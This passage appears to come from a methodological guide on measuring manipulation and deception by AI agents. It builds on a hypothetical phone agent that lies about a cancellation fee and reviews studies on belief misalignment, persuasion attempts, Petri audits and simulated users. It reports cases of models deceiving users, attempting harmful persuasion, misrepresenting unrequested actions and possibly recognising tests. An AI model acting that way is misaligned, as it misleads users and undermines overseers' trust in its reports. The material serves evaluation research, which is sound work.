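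The result gives the developer good evidence that this agent keeps more of these simulated customers when it is free to depart from the record, which is a reason to hold back the agent and find out what it says. The experiment doesn't show that lies about the fee caused the difference, because the placeholders might also have made the control agent less persuasive in other ways. Comparing the amounts quoted in the tested agent's calls with the recorded fees would help settle this.

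The 15 points depend on the model that plays the customer and on his role specification. The phone company's real customers might be more or less trusting, so neither they nor a regulator can use the figure to estimate how many people the agent would mislead.

A small difference would be harder to interpret. If the control agent had kept 38 contracts instead of 10, the difference would be one point, with an interval from about −7 to 9. The tested agent might be honest, or its lies might have failed, or the customer might stay whatever anyone tells him. The developer can check the last possibility with a third agent that always quotes a false $200 fee. If that agent keeps no more contracts than the honest one, the customer's decisions can't show whether the tested agent lies about the fee.

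## Scoring manipulation by what the simulated person believes

A developer can score manipulation by how far the agent moves a simulated person's *elicited belief* away from the truth. An elicited belief is the probability or rating that a person, real or simulated, gives when asked. This score can reveal a lie that didn't change the person's decision. For example, if an agent lies about the cost of cancelling a phone contract to a customer who would have kept it anyway, the customer's estimate of that cost can still show the lie's effect. But a language model generates the simulated person's answers, so they need more checking than a database entry.

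### Asking without disturbing the call

For the phone company, the method has five steps:

1. Choose a proposition that the records settle, such as "cancelling today would cost this customer more than $50". His record gives a fee of $0, so the proposition is false.
2. Before the call, ask the simulated customer how likely it is to be true.
3. Run the call with the tested agent.
4. Ask the same question again.
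5. Repeat the call from the same starting point with the honest control agent, which has to quote the record, and compare the answers with each other and with the truth.

Asking the question can change the call. A customer who hadn't thought about fees may start to worry once someone mentions $50, and then raise the subject with the agent. Researchers who work with real people can only reduce this problem. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of people talking to a manipulative GPT-4o, added distractor questions at the start. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* took its baseline ratings before the rest of the opening survey, so that the ratings would be less fresh in people's minds during the conversation.

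With a simulated customer, the developer can ask a copy instead. They save the role specification and the conversation so far, add the question to a copy, record the answer and delete the copy. The original conversation continues without the question. Asking 50 copies also shows how much the answers vary. The question should come from someone other than the agent and address the customer in his role. Even so, it may create the belief it asks about. A first answer of .30 could be a guess about phone contracts in general that the model made only when asked.

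Alternatively, a separate model can read the transcript and estimate what the customer believes. This works on old logs, even if the model that played the customer is no longer available. But a reply like "I see, okay" fits a belief of .2 as well as one of .9. If the customer says little, the estimate mostly reflects how convincing the agent sounds to the separate model. Developers can test for this by comparing the separate model's estimates with answers from copies of the customer model on a sample of calls.

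### .55 or .80

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the customer's average belief in a fee above $50 is .30 before the call. It rises to .85 if the agent lies and falls to .05 if he talks to the honest control instead. The lie raised his belief by .55, but his belief ended .80 higher than it would have after the honest call. The difference of .25 is the amount by which the honest agent would have lowered his initial belief.

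The table adds two cases, based on the assumptions that his belief stays the same if the agent avoids the subject, and that the honest control would lower that belief to .05 even in a customer who expected a fee.

| What the agent does | Before | After | Change | Above the honest control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says the fee is $200 | .30 | .85 | +.55 | .80 |
| Quotes the record | .30 | .05 | −.25 | 0 |
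| Avoids the subject | .30 | .30 | 0 | .25 |
| Says $200 to a customer who already expects a fee | .85 | .85 | 0 | .80 |

The .80 figure is better for judging the agent. The before-and-after change depends on how wrong the customer already was, so the lie in the last row scores 0 because he already believed it. The control also accounts for anything that happens in every call. If talking about cancellation makes customers suspect a fee, they will suspect it with both agents.

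The .80 includes .25 for ignorance that the agent didn't cause. Counting this against the agent seems fair here, because the customer has to learn the fee from the agent, which could have told him in one sentence. It would be unfair if the agent had no reason to mention the fee. In that case the honest control shouldn't mention it either, so the customer's belief would presumably stay at .30 and the two figures would agree. The developer therefore has to decide what an honest agent would volunteer, preferably before seeing any results. This choice has a limited effect on the score. As long as the honest agent leaves the customer's belief between 0 and .30, the effect of the lie is between .55 and .85.

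Developers should report .80 as the effect of the agent's dishonesty and print all three readings beside it. Readers can then work out the .55, which measures only how much worse informed he was after the call than before.

### Belief misalignment

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, proposed a before-and-after score for conversations between two language models. Let $s$ be a list of facts, each 1 if true and 0 if false, and let $b^t$ be the listener's belief in each fact after the speaker's $t$-th message. If the speaker sends $n$ messages, the *belief misalignment* is

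$$R = \frac{1}{n}\left(\lVert s - b^{n} \rVert_1 - \lVert s - b^{0} \rVert_1\right),$$

where each pair of bars adds up the listener's errors over all the facts. A positive score means that the listener ended up further from the truth. If the phone company's agent sends five messages, the lie scores (.85 − .30)/5 = .11 and the honest call scores (.05 − .30)/5 = −.05. Because of the division by $n$, the same lie scores lower in a longer call, so developers should compare calls of similar length or leave the division out.

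In the paper's four tasks, a seller invites a buyer to view a house, a nutritionist advises a patient, a charity worker asks for a donation, and two players divide books, hats and balls. A language model infers the listener's beliefs from the conversation.

In an extra example, a customer asks whether a laptop has a touchscreen. It doesn't, but the agent responds by praising its "vibrant, responsive panel". By the end, the customer is wrong about three of the laptop's five features. A judge looking for deceptive messages found none, but the paper reports a belief misalignment of 0.6. That seems to be the share of features he had wrong (3/5), because with seven messages from the agent, the formula gives at most 3/7, or 0.43, before any rescaling.

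Abdulhai and colleagues compared this measure with four others by having 20 people rate 60 conversations for deception on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Measure | What it counts | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Belief misalignment | Movement away from the truth | .788 |
| Deceptive regret | Any change in belief, in either direction | .738 |
| Deception count | Messages that a judge calls deceptive | .672 |
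| Falsehood count | Messages that a judge calls false | .609 |
| Deception rating | A judge's rating of each message from 1 to 5 | .584 |

The two measures based on beliefs did best. But with only 60 conversations, the 95% interval around belief misalignment's .788 runs from about .67 to .87, so its lead over deceptive regret could be due to chance. One conversation still gives a good reason to prefer belief misalignment. In it, an honest seller corrected both of a buyer's mistakes. The conversation scored 2 on deceptive regret, near the top of that measure's usual range, but −.667 on belief misalignment.

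Abdulhai and colleagues rescaled the published scores to run from 0 to 1, which makes them easy to misread. Raw scores in the house task generally ranged from −1 to 0.5, so if the rescaling was linear, a conversation that changed nothing would score about .67. The task's average was .42, which would mean that buyers usually ended up closer to the truth. The scores can still rank models, but .42 doesn't mean that sellers deceived 42% of buyers.

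Telling a model to be honest did not reliably lower its score. In the house task, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored .68 with no instruction about honesty, .75 when told to be honest and .47 when told to lie. Either the instructions backfired or the score reflected something other than dishonesty. A prompt alone is therefore not enough to create an honest control, which is a reason to have a program fill in the figures.

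The score also depends on how trusting the listener is. In the paper's formal model, the listener assumes each statement is true with probability $1-\epsilon$. By Bayes' rule, a lie about the fee would raise the customer's belief from .30 to .79 if $\epsilon$ is .1, but only to .50 if $\epsilon$ is .3. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can overstate deception when the listener is gullible and understate it when the listener is sceptical. They say their listener is rational and avoids this problem. However, that listener is a prompted language model, which has no $\epsilon$ to set.

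Abdulhai and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B to lower its belief misalignment in the house task. The trained model scored .11, which is 77.6% lower than the standard instruction-tuned version's .49. The paper reports no significant loss of performance, but the task reward was .40 instead of .53, about a quarter lower. Fine-tuning on a filtered set of conversations reduced misalignment less, to .25, and kept the reward at .52. Training and testing used the same measure, so the improvement doesn't show that people would find the trained seller more honest.

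### Beliefs that depend on each other

A single question can miss how the agent misled the customer. In the misleading but truthful call, the agent says only that two-year contracts carry a $200 fee. Suppose the customer thinks there is a .25 chance that he has such a contract. He puts the chance of a fee at .9 if he does and .1 if he doesn't. His belief in the fee is then

$$.25 \times .9 + .75 \times .1 = .30.$$

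If the agent's remark raises his belief about the contract to .94, his belief in the fee rises to about .85, even though the agent said nothing false. Asking him about the contract as well would show how the remark raised his belief in the fee.

Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, built a simulated person whose beliefs form a Bayesian network. In this kind of diagram, each belief has a table of probabilities that depend on the beliefs feeding into it. For each topic, one language model proposes four related beliefs and the links between them. Another model scores every combination of those beliefs being true or false, and a program calculates the probability tables from those scores.

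At each turn, a language model splits the persuader's message into separate arguments. It rates how strongly each argument supports the persuader's side, $p$, and how relevant it is to a given belief, $r$. The argument also has a force $w$, which depends on its use of logic, emotion or authority and on which of these sways the simulated person. With $f = wr/3$ and $u = 2(p - .5)$, the program multiplies the odds of that belief by

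$$\text{LR} = \begin{cases} 1 + fu & \text{if } u > 0,\\ 1/(1 + f|u|) & \text{if } u < 0,\end{cases}$$

and leaves them unchanged if $u = 0$. Linked beliefs move too, and a language model then writes the person's reply from the updated network. The belief is again a number that a program can read, although language models still supply the ratings that move it.

This rule would need changing for the phone company. An argument with $f = 1$ and $u = 1$ doubles the odds, raising a belief from .30 to .46, so reaching .85 would take about four such arguments. Changing this slowly may suit opinions such as "Social media are making people stupid", one of the study's topics. But a customer has good reason to change their belief more when the company states its own fee.

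The human data come from 255 conversations with GPT-5, each with a different participant. In most of them, participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before the conversation, after each of GPT-5's messages and at the end. To test the fit, Moore and colleagues started the simulated people from participants' beliefs on one topic and compared the outcomes with those of other participants with similar starting beliefs. The average error was .1429 for the network, and .1450 and .1454 for two ordinary language-model targets. Predicting one participant's outcome from another's gave an error of .1507. Moore and colleagues call this a pilot signal, and the gaps are too small to choose between the simulators, though a language model judged the network's conversations more human-like than the others'.

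They also warn that repeated questions can change people's behaviour and may encourage them to keep their answers steady. Copying a simulated customer avoids this, because each copy hears the question only once. But a comparison with people who answered after every message would still include the questions' effect on those people.

### Reading the belief after every round

*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) measured beliefs before the first round and after each of ten rounds in simulated social networks, where one or two agents tried to persuade the rest. Instead of asking for a number, it offered seven answers and computed the probability $p_k$ that the model would choose each one. The belief is

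$$b = \sum_{k=1}^{7} p_k \,\frac{k-1}{6}.$$

This avoids relying on a single sampled answer. But an agent certain to choose the middle answer and one split evenly between the two extremes both get .5, so developers should keep all seven probabilities. The scale also measures agreement rather than the chance that a fee applies. In the phone company case, offering "yes" and "no" and recording the probability of "yes" would be better.

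The persuaded agents rarely wrote that they had changed their minds. In the analysis of messages, which covered two of the study's five networks, only 0.18% of their messages reversed a position and 12.4% softened one. Yet when GPT-4o ran a network with one persuader, 53.4% of the other agents finished on the persuader's side after moving at least .10 towards it. The first two percentages count messages, the third counts agents, and they come from different sets of runs. Still, someone reading only the messages would probably miss much of this movement, which is a reason not to infer beliefs from the transcript alone. However, the question may also detect shifts that make little difference to what the agents do.

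The study also asked each model the same question with no role or conversation. When two persuaders argued opposite sides, average beliefs ended close to these answers, which suggests that a simulated person's final belief can depend heavily on the model playing them. Asking the model the phone customer's question in the same way would show how much of his initial .30 comes from the model's general expectations.

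Developers should keep belief readings out of the simulated person's prompt. According to the paper, the agents' persona text depends on their current belief. If the program updates that text after each reading, the measurement can influence what the agents do next.

### Testing the answers

A small change in wording can change the answer, so developers should ask the question in several ways, including its opposite. Suppose the customer gives a probability of .85 that the fee is above $50 and .30 that it is $50 or less. These add up to 1.15 instead of 1. The second answer implies a probability of .70 that the fee is above $50, so the developer could report the average, .775, and the gap of .15. That gap is tolerable if the effect being measured is .80, but too large if the effect is .10.

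The customer's stated belief may also not match what the customer does next. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) measured stated beliefs and behaviour separately for this reason. The phone customer is instructed to cancel unless cancelling costs over $50, so customers who state a high probability that it does should tend to stay. In each call, the developer can have a copy of the customer answer the belief question, while the original makes the decision without hearing it. If customers whose copies answer .85 cancel as often as those whose copies answer .05, the answers aren't a sound basis for scoring the agent. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* also tested putting a model's stated beliefs into its role-play prompt. In a manipulation test, that would bring the question back into the conversation.

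Politeness is harder to separate from belief. Moore and colleagues tested a persuader that only repeated that the proposition was true or false. On a scale from 0 to 1, an ordinary language-model target moved .076 more for this persuader than for GPT-5, while the network moved .069 less. In one case, a target's belief changed by .89 when the persuader just repeated that governments should not have the right to censor the internet, but by less than .01 in response to GPT-5's arguments. On the phone, though, a customer can reasonably believe a plain statement of the fee, so the test there should use a claim he knows to be wrong, such as that he asked for a more expensive plan last week. If his belief in that claim rises too, he is probably just agreeing with the agent.

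Developers should also test the reverse lie, in which the record shows a $200 fee and the agent says that cancelling is free. Moore and colleagues found one target that moved from .01 to .93 when GPT-5 argued for giving felons back the vote, but stayed at .99 when it argued against. A simulated customer who believes only one of the two lies about the fee may likewise be following the model's own leanings.

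Finally, the customer may know things he shouldn't. The phone customer's role specification doesn't mention the fee, so his answer before the call should be the same whether the recorded fee is $0 or $200. If it averages .10 in one case and .60 in the other, the fee has leaked into his prompt. *Ask WhAI* (2025), a system for studying the beliefs of language models playing roles such as doctors, lets the experimenter limit an agent to its own history and keeps some laboratory results hidden until someone orders the test.

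A model that infers the customer's beliefs should also get the transcript and the role specification, but not the customer's record. If it is told that the fee is $0, it might infer that the customer has worked this out, and so underestimate how far the agent misled him. Abdulhai and colleagues say in their main text that this model gets the conversation and the listener's private information, but in their appendix they assign the task to the judge, which also has the true facts.

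## Scoring manipulation by what the agent says and tries

If a phone agent tells a customer that his free cancellation will cost $200, the statement is false however he responds. A developer can therefore score the agent's own messages and actions instead of what the simulated customer does or believes afterwards. This gives an attempt rate, which also counts failed lies. A program can check some statements automatically, for example by comparing the fee the agent states with the fee on record, but a judge has to read the conversation to detect omissions, pressure and true but misleading statements.

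### Comparing claims with the record

The mechanical check has four steps:

1. Find each factual claim in the agent's messages and write it down as an item and a value, such as "this customer's cancellation fee: $200".
2. Look up the value that the record held when the agent sent the message.
3. Compare the two, allowing for rounding.
4. Search the log for an earlier tool result that showed the agent the true value.

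The timing matters because agents change records. If an agent correctly quotes a $50 fee and then waives it, the final database shows $0, and a program that checked only the final database would mark a true statement as false. Searching the log distinguishes an agent that read $0 and said $200 from one that never opened the record and was guessing.

| What the agent says | What the program compares it with | Where language gets in the way |
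|---|---|---|
| "Cancelling will cost you $200" | The fee on his record | The amount may refer to someone else's contract |
| "I've booked an engineer for Tuesday" | The bookings and the log of tool calls | "Tuesday" has to become a date |
| "The system won't let me cancel today" | What the cancellation tool returned, if the agent called it | The agent may paraphrase an error message |
| "This price ends tonight" | The offer's end date | The agent may only hint at a deadline |

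Only the first step requires understanding language. Searching for dollar amounts isn't enough, because it would match the true statement "two-year contracts carry a $200 fee, but yours doesn't" and miss the false one "you'd be out a couple of hundred." The developer can make the agent send figures through a tool, or have a language model extract the claims. That model only has to identify what the agent claimed, not whether the claim was manipulative, so a person can check its work quickly.

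An agent can pass this check and still manipulate. The remark about two-year contracts is misleading even though it matches the record. An agent that avoids the subject of fees makes no claim to compare with the record, and emotional pressure such as "you'd really be letting me down" can't be checked against it either.

### Asking a judge whether the agent tried

*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Attempt to Persuade Eval, a test from the research organisation FAR.AI that scores only attempts to persuade. One model has instructions to persuade a user of a statement over three rounds of conversation. A second model plays the user, whose belief in the statement starts at no more than 20 out of 100. A judge reads each of the persuader's messages in context and decides whether it was an attempt, meaning content apparently meant to shape, reinforce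 or change someone's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions. Another model identifies refusals.

The test has 600 statements in six equal groups: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, undermining human control of AI, and plainly harmful acts such as mass murder and human trafficking. Every model tried to persuade on the harmless topics. On the 100 statements about plainly harmful acts, GPT-4o tried on 59 and Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on around 30 each, while o3, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 refused almost every time. When Kowal and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly for help with the same 100 acts, it refused every request, so its safeguards against helping with a crime evidently didn't extend to persuading someone else to commit one. After they fine-tuned GPT-4o to remove its safeguards, it tried to persuade in 93% to 100% of cases, depending on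 the kind of harm.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. The models were also acting on instructions, as in MakeMePay. Persuasion is much broader than manipulation. The phone agent's honest offer of a cheaper plan would count as an attempt to persuade, so its developer would have to ask the judge a narrower question, such as whether the agent tried to mislead or pressure the customer.

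The judge sometimes disagreed with people even on the broad question. Three researchers labelled a sample of messages that deliberately included unusual cases and left out refusals, and the judge matched their majority label 84% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was .66. On the plainly harmful topics, kappa was only .55, although the researchers agreed with one another at .76 on a similar scale. The judge was therefore less dependable than a person on the topics that matter most for safety.

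Kowal and colleagues found that the judge was less accurate on finer scales. They told persuaders to write with a given strength and asked the judge to identify that strength. With GPT-4o, accuracy fell from .86 on the coarsest scale to .02 with 100 levels, about what guessing would achieve. At 100 levels, the judge kept giving certain values, such as 85, whatever the true strength. A yes-or-no question about a defined tactic is a better basis for a score than a rating of how manipulative a message feels.

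### Audits run by another model

Tests that give an agent fixed instructions to persuade can't show what it does unprompted. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced a tool for studying this unprompted behavior. A researcher describes a situation in ordinary language, and a model called the auditor plays the user in a conversation with the model under test, inventing the tools and their results. The auditor can also rewind the conversation and try another approach. A judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on 36 dimensions, including deception of the user.

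The first release came with 111 such descriptions. Anthropic ran them on 14 models, using five models both as auditors and as judges, which produced 2,775 scores for each model under test. In preliminary experiments, when a judge scored the same transcripts twice, the two sets of scores typically correlated at .75 to .85. If the inconsistency is random, a judge whose two sets correlate at .80 can't correlate with anything else, including human labels, above about $\sqrt{.80}$, or .89.

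Averaging several judges' scores reduces that noise but doesn't reduce any bias they share. The judges also had individual biases. GPT-5 appeared to rate GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o4-mini as less misaligned than other judges did, and o4-mini tended to give scores of either 1 or 10 and to underrate worrying transcripts. Anthropic found that judges invented fewer details when they first had to quote the passages they relied on. It also warns that the default judge may miss subtle misalignment and flag harmless behaviour.

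Anthropic published no figure for how well Petri's judge matches human labels. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) report in *Bloom* that scores from a companion tool, which measures how often and how severely one chosen behaviour occurs, correlate strongly with their own hand labels. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the scores are accurate. A judge that scored every transcript two points too high would still correlate perfectly with the labels. To estimate how often an agent lies, developers need to know how many lies the judge misses and how many honest runs it flags.

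Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports that Grok 4 would take an action nobody had asked for and then misrepresent it when questioned. A judge scored these transcripts, but a program could partly check for this kind of deception by comparing the model's account with the log of its tool calls. The log shows what the model did even when the auditor has made up everything else.

The phone company's $0 fee, however, would exist in Petri only in text that the auditor wrote, so a developer who already has a customer database should keep it and use a model only for the customer and the judge. Petri's auditors also search for bad behaviour instead of sampling ordinary calls, so Anthropic treats the scores as useful for comparing models but rarely meaningful in absolute terms.

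Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that Petri's results will seem neutral. The current documentation, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, shows how to specify a separate model for each role. Developers comparing agents should use the same auditor and judge models for every agent.

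### Whether conduct can stand in for effect

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro, covering public policy, finance and health in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. They found no consistent link between using more manipulative tactics and changing more minds. Such a link would have let developers read transcripts instead of running human experiments.

Participants first gave a view from 0 to 100 on a policy, how to divide an investment between two funds, or a choice between two food supplements. A third of them then read information cards that favoured one side. The others talked for at least five exchanges to a model with a hidden goal. In some of these conversations the model was explicitly told to use manipulative tactics, and in the rest it was told not to deceive or invent misinformation. Everyone then gave a final view and decided whether to act on it,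 for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment. The organisations, funds and supplements were fictitious, and Akbulut and colleagues told participants so afterwards.

A judge searched the model's responses for eight tactics: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning an out-group, casting doubt on other sources, casting doubt on the person's own perception, false promises, social pressure and false urgency. It searched only responses from the policy studies, where Akbulut and colleagues had validated it. The percentages of people below are calculated from their published counts and odds ratios.

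| Policy studies | Told to manipulate | Given only the goal | Information cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses with at least one tactic | 30.3% | 8.8% | Not applicable |
| Opponents who changed sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Others who moved at least halfway to full agreement | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| People who signed the petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| People who donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |

The model told to manipulate used manipulative tactics in more than three times as many responses as the model given only the goal, but none of its results with people were significantly different. Most of the model's advantage over the cards seems to have come from ordinary argument and conversation.

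The results differed between health and finance. In the health studies, 55% of those who initially preferred the other supplement switched when the model was told to manipulate them, compared with 41% when it was given only the goal and 46% with the cards. In finance, more people's existing preferences grew stronger when the model was told to manipulate them, but the number who switched did not change significantly. These studies didn't count tactics, so they show that the instructions sometimes mattered, but not whether the number of tactics did.

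In the policy studies, people were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when it maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources. The association with guilt could appear even if guilt helped a little, because a model might appeal to guilt when someone is already resisting. Akbulut and colleagues also didn't correct these results for multiple comparisons.

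A conduct score therefore shows whether the agent behaves badly, not how much it changes people. Developers should also state whether the score counts responses or conversations. If manipulative tactics appeared independently in 8.8% of responses, about 37% of five-response conversations would contain at least one, because $1 - .912^5 \approx .37$. Tactics probably cluster within conversations, so developers should count the conversations that contain them directly.

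### Correcting the judge's mistakes

Using a judge to score manipulation has a real drawback, because it brings back the subjectivity that automatic scoring avoids. But a transcript doesn't change between readings, so developers can have careful readers label a sample, count the judge's mistakes and adjust the result. They can't correct a simulated customer's gullibility this way, because his role specification doesn't define how easily he should give in.

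The adjustment needs two numbers. *Sensitivity* is the share of runs with a lie that the judge flags, and *specificity* is the share of runs without a lie that it passes. If $p$ is the true share of runs with a lie, the expected share of flagged runs is

$$q = \text{Se}\,p + (1-\text{Sp})(1-p),$$

which rearranges to

$$p = \frac{q-(1-\text{Sp})}{\text{Se}+\text{Sp}-1}.$$

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

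Suppose the phone company's agent lies in 60 of 200 runs, and the judge has a sensitivity of .90 and a specificity of .95. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The judge catches 54 of the lies and wrongly flags 7 of the 140 honest runs. It therefore flags 61 runs, or .305, and the correction gives

$$p = \frac{.305-.05}{.90+.95-1} = \frac{.255}{.85} = .30.$$

This recovers the true rate, but it doesn't show which 7 of the 61 accusations are false. The 95% interval runs from about .22 to .38 if the developer knows the judge's error rates exactly. If those rates come from 50 labelled runs with lies and 100 without, the interval widens to about .21 to .39.

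The correction fails when the labelled lies are easier to spot than the agent's own. Suppose the developer measured the sensitivity of .90 on blatant lies, but half of the agent's 60 lies are subtle and the judge catches only 30% of those. It now catches 27 blatant lies and 9 subtle ones, and with the same 7 false alarms it flags 43 runs. The formula gives

$$p = \frac{.215-.05}{.85} \approx .19,$$

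or about 39 runs instead of 60. The true sensitivity was .60, and using that figure would have given .30 again. An agent that told 60 lies, all of them subtle, would trigger only 25 flags and get a corrected rate of about .09. It would look far more honest than the first agent despite lying just as often.

A developer can detect this by reading runs that the judge passed. If the sensitivity is .90, only 6 of the 139 passed runs contain lies, so a random sample of 50 should include about two of them. In the case where half the lies are subtle, 24 of the 157 passed runs contain lies, and a sample of 50 should include seven or eight. The readers need the customer's record and the tool log, or they may miss the same lies as the judge. The developer can also test the judge on claims that a program has already found to be false, much as the missing phone actions were used to test the judge of role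 fidelity.

The accuracy of Akbulut and colleagues' judge depended heavily on the sample. On clear examples labelled by experts, it had an accuracy of .948 and a sensitivity of .938, which imply a specificity of about .95. On a harder set of responses that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, accuracy fell to .573. Ordinary transcripts contain both clear and hard cases, in proportions that change with the agent, so neither sample's figures can be used in the formula unadjusted.

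False alarms distort the measured rate most when manipulation is rare. If the error rates from the clear examples applied to the overall count of tactics, the 8.8% of responses in the policy studies would fall to about 5%, while the 30.3% would fall only to about 29%. These corrected figures are only illustrative, because the judge checked each response for eight tactics and so had eight chances to raise a false alarm.

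The formula assumes that each run has a correct label, which is harder to defend for pressure and guilt. When experts reviewed a small part of the harder set, they agreed with the judge slightly more than with lay readers. But their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was .15 with the judge and −.046 with the lay readers. Both values are so close to zero that it seems at least as reasonable to conclude that the borderline cases have no settled answer as to count the difference in the judge's favour, as Akbulut and colleagues do. A corrected rate of "undue pressure" may therefore be little more than one group's opinion, whereas a corrected rate of lies about the fee can be a good estimate of something definite. Developers should report the rate for pressure separately and say how far the human readers agreed.

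### What the customer gives the agent a chance to do

A conduct score depends on whether the simulated customer says anything that gives the agent a reason to lie, though not on whether he believes the lie. If he agrees to stay after the first greeting, for example, the agent has no reason to invent a fee.

In a later revision of their paper, Kowal and colleagues reran the harmful topics with a different model as the user. GPT-4o refused to persuade 28% of the time when it also played the user, and 19% when Gemini 2.5 Pro did. With 100 topics, a gap of that size could be due to chance. The attempt rate also varied with the judge, from .56 to .65 with one simulated user and from .57 to .74 with the other.

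Akbulut and colleagues found a larger gap when they replaced their human participants with simulated ones. The share of responses with manipulative tactics rose from 30.3% to 64.5% when the model was instructed to manipulate, and from 8.8% to 22.3% when it had only the goal. They attribute this to differences in how real and simulated participants interact. Their method also allowed more adversarial prompts when no real person would read the output, so the simulated participants may not account for the whole increase.

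The way a scenario presents an opportunity also affects what the test measures. Early versions of Petri's auditor asked leading questions such as "Are there any authorities that should know?", so they tested whether a model would take a hint rather than what it would do by itself. For the second version, Anthropic made the scenarios more realistic, partly so that models would be less likely to recognise a test. Several models then took fewer unrequested actions. Transcripts suggested that some had missed or ignored opportunities that now came later and among more routine material, so the lower scores didn't necessarily mean better conduct.

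Developers can allow for this by counting the agent's opportunities to manipulate. Suppose the phone agent lies in a third of the calls in which the customer asks what cancelling will cost, and never otherwise. If one simulated customer asks in 180 of 200 calls and another asks in 90 of 200, the agent tells 60 lies to the first and 30 to the second. The attempt rates across all calls are .30 and .15, but the rate in calls where the customer asks is one third for both.

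The agent's earlier messages can also affect whether the customer asks his question, for instance if the agent steers him towards a discount. The developer can avoid this by starting every agent from a saved conversation that ends with the question. But this misses lies that an agent would have volunteered earlier, so the developer still needs to let some calls run freely from the start.

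## Comparing simulated people with real ones

The number of lies a phone agent tells depends partly on how often customers ask what cancelling costs, and simulated customers may ask more or less often than real ones. To find out, researchers have to replace the simulated customers with real people, which they have now done for customer service. The comparisons for persuasion are less direct, although such comparisons matter more for manipulation tests.

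### 451 people in the customer's place

For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 US adults to play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks. Each participant read the customer's instructions, chatted with an agent built on GPT-5.2 and filled in a survey. Three separate groups each covered every task, giving 495 conversations. Then 31 language models played the same customers with the same agent.

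The study sums up the comparison in a User-Sim Index (USI), which runs from 0 to 100:

$$\text{USI} = \frac{1}{6}\Big(D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + 100\,(1-\text{ECE}) + \text{Eval}\Big).$$

The first four terms compare simulated and real customers on their style, the information they give, how they handle uncertainty and questions, and how they react when things go wrong. ECE, the expected calibration error, is the gap between the agent's success rates with the two groups, averaged over five levels of task difficulty. Eval is the agreement between the two groups' survey ratings.

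Programs compute the four behaviour terms by searching for words and patterns. If simulated customers do something at rate $M$ and people do it at rate $H$, the score is

$$100 \times \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}.$$

People wrote messages of three words or fewer in 29.0% of their turns and GPT-4o did so in 1.0%, which gives an index score of about 7. A simulated customer scores 67 whether it pushes back twice as often as people do or half as often, because the formula ignores the direction of the difference. These are opposite faults in a manipulation test, so developers need the underlying rates as well as the index.

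| Who plays the customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Reaction to errors | Ratings | ECE (lower is better) | USI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other groups of people | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | .081 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | .119 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 72.1 | .172 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 73.7 | .096 | 71.2 |
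| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.2 | 70.9 | 75.4 | 74.8 | 73.3 | .125 | 69.5 |
| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 67.4 | .140 | 62.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 72.7 | .081 | 60.3 |
| HumanLM-opinion | 30.1 | 19.5 | 38.5 | 50.7 | 61.6 | .192 | 46.9 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 models, at 76.0, compared with 92.7 between groups of people. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8% with one of them. That figure is slightly inflated because it is the highest of many results, but a gap of 14 points is too large to be due to chance alone.

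Zhou and colleagues attribute the higher success to simulated customers who disclose more at the start, cooperate through the agent's mistakes and rarely push back. In one airline task, the agent pointed out that a reservation was for a different trip from the one the customer had described. GPT-4o, playing the customer, apologised and approved adding three bags to that reservation. A person with the same task refused to confirm the agent's changes and wrote "Wrong reservation" twice. The researchers picked this example to illustrate the pattern, so it doesn't show how common such approvals are. Neither do the word searches, which cover all of a customer's messages, not just those that follow an error.

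A simulated customer can talk like a person without producing the results a person would. GPT-5.1 had the most human-like reactions to errors, yet its calibration error was among the larger ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched people's success rates as closely as one group of people matched another, but its conversations resembled people's much less closely. A developer who only wants to estimate an agent's success rate might reasonably choose Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The index doesn't measure whether a simulated customer would believe a false cancellation fee.

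Two features of the study complicate the comparison. A GPT-5 judge screened the human conversations, partly for how well participants had played their role, and the researchers kept only those that passed. This probably removed some muddled conversations and so raised the human success rate. If so, the gap between simulated customers and unscreened participants would be wider. Participants could also see some of the agent's reasoning and tool activity, which simulated customers in τ-bench cannot see. This would make it harder for the agent to deceive participants about, for example, a fee they had watched it look up.

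### What a participant can know about success

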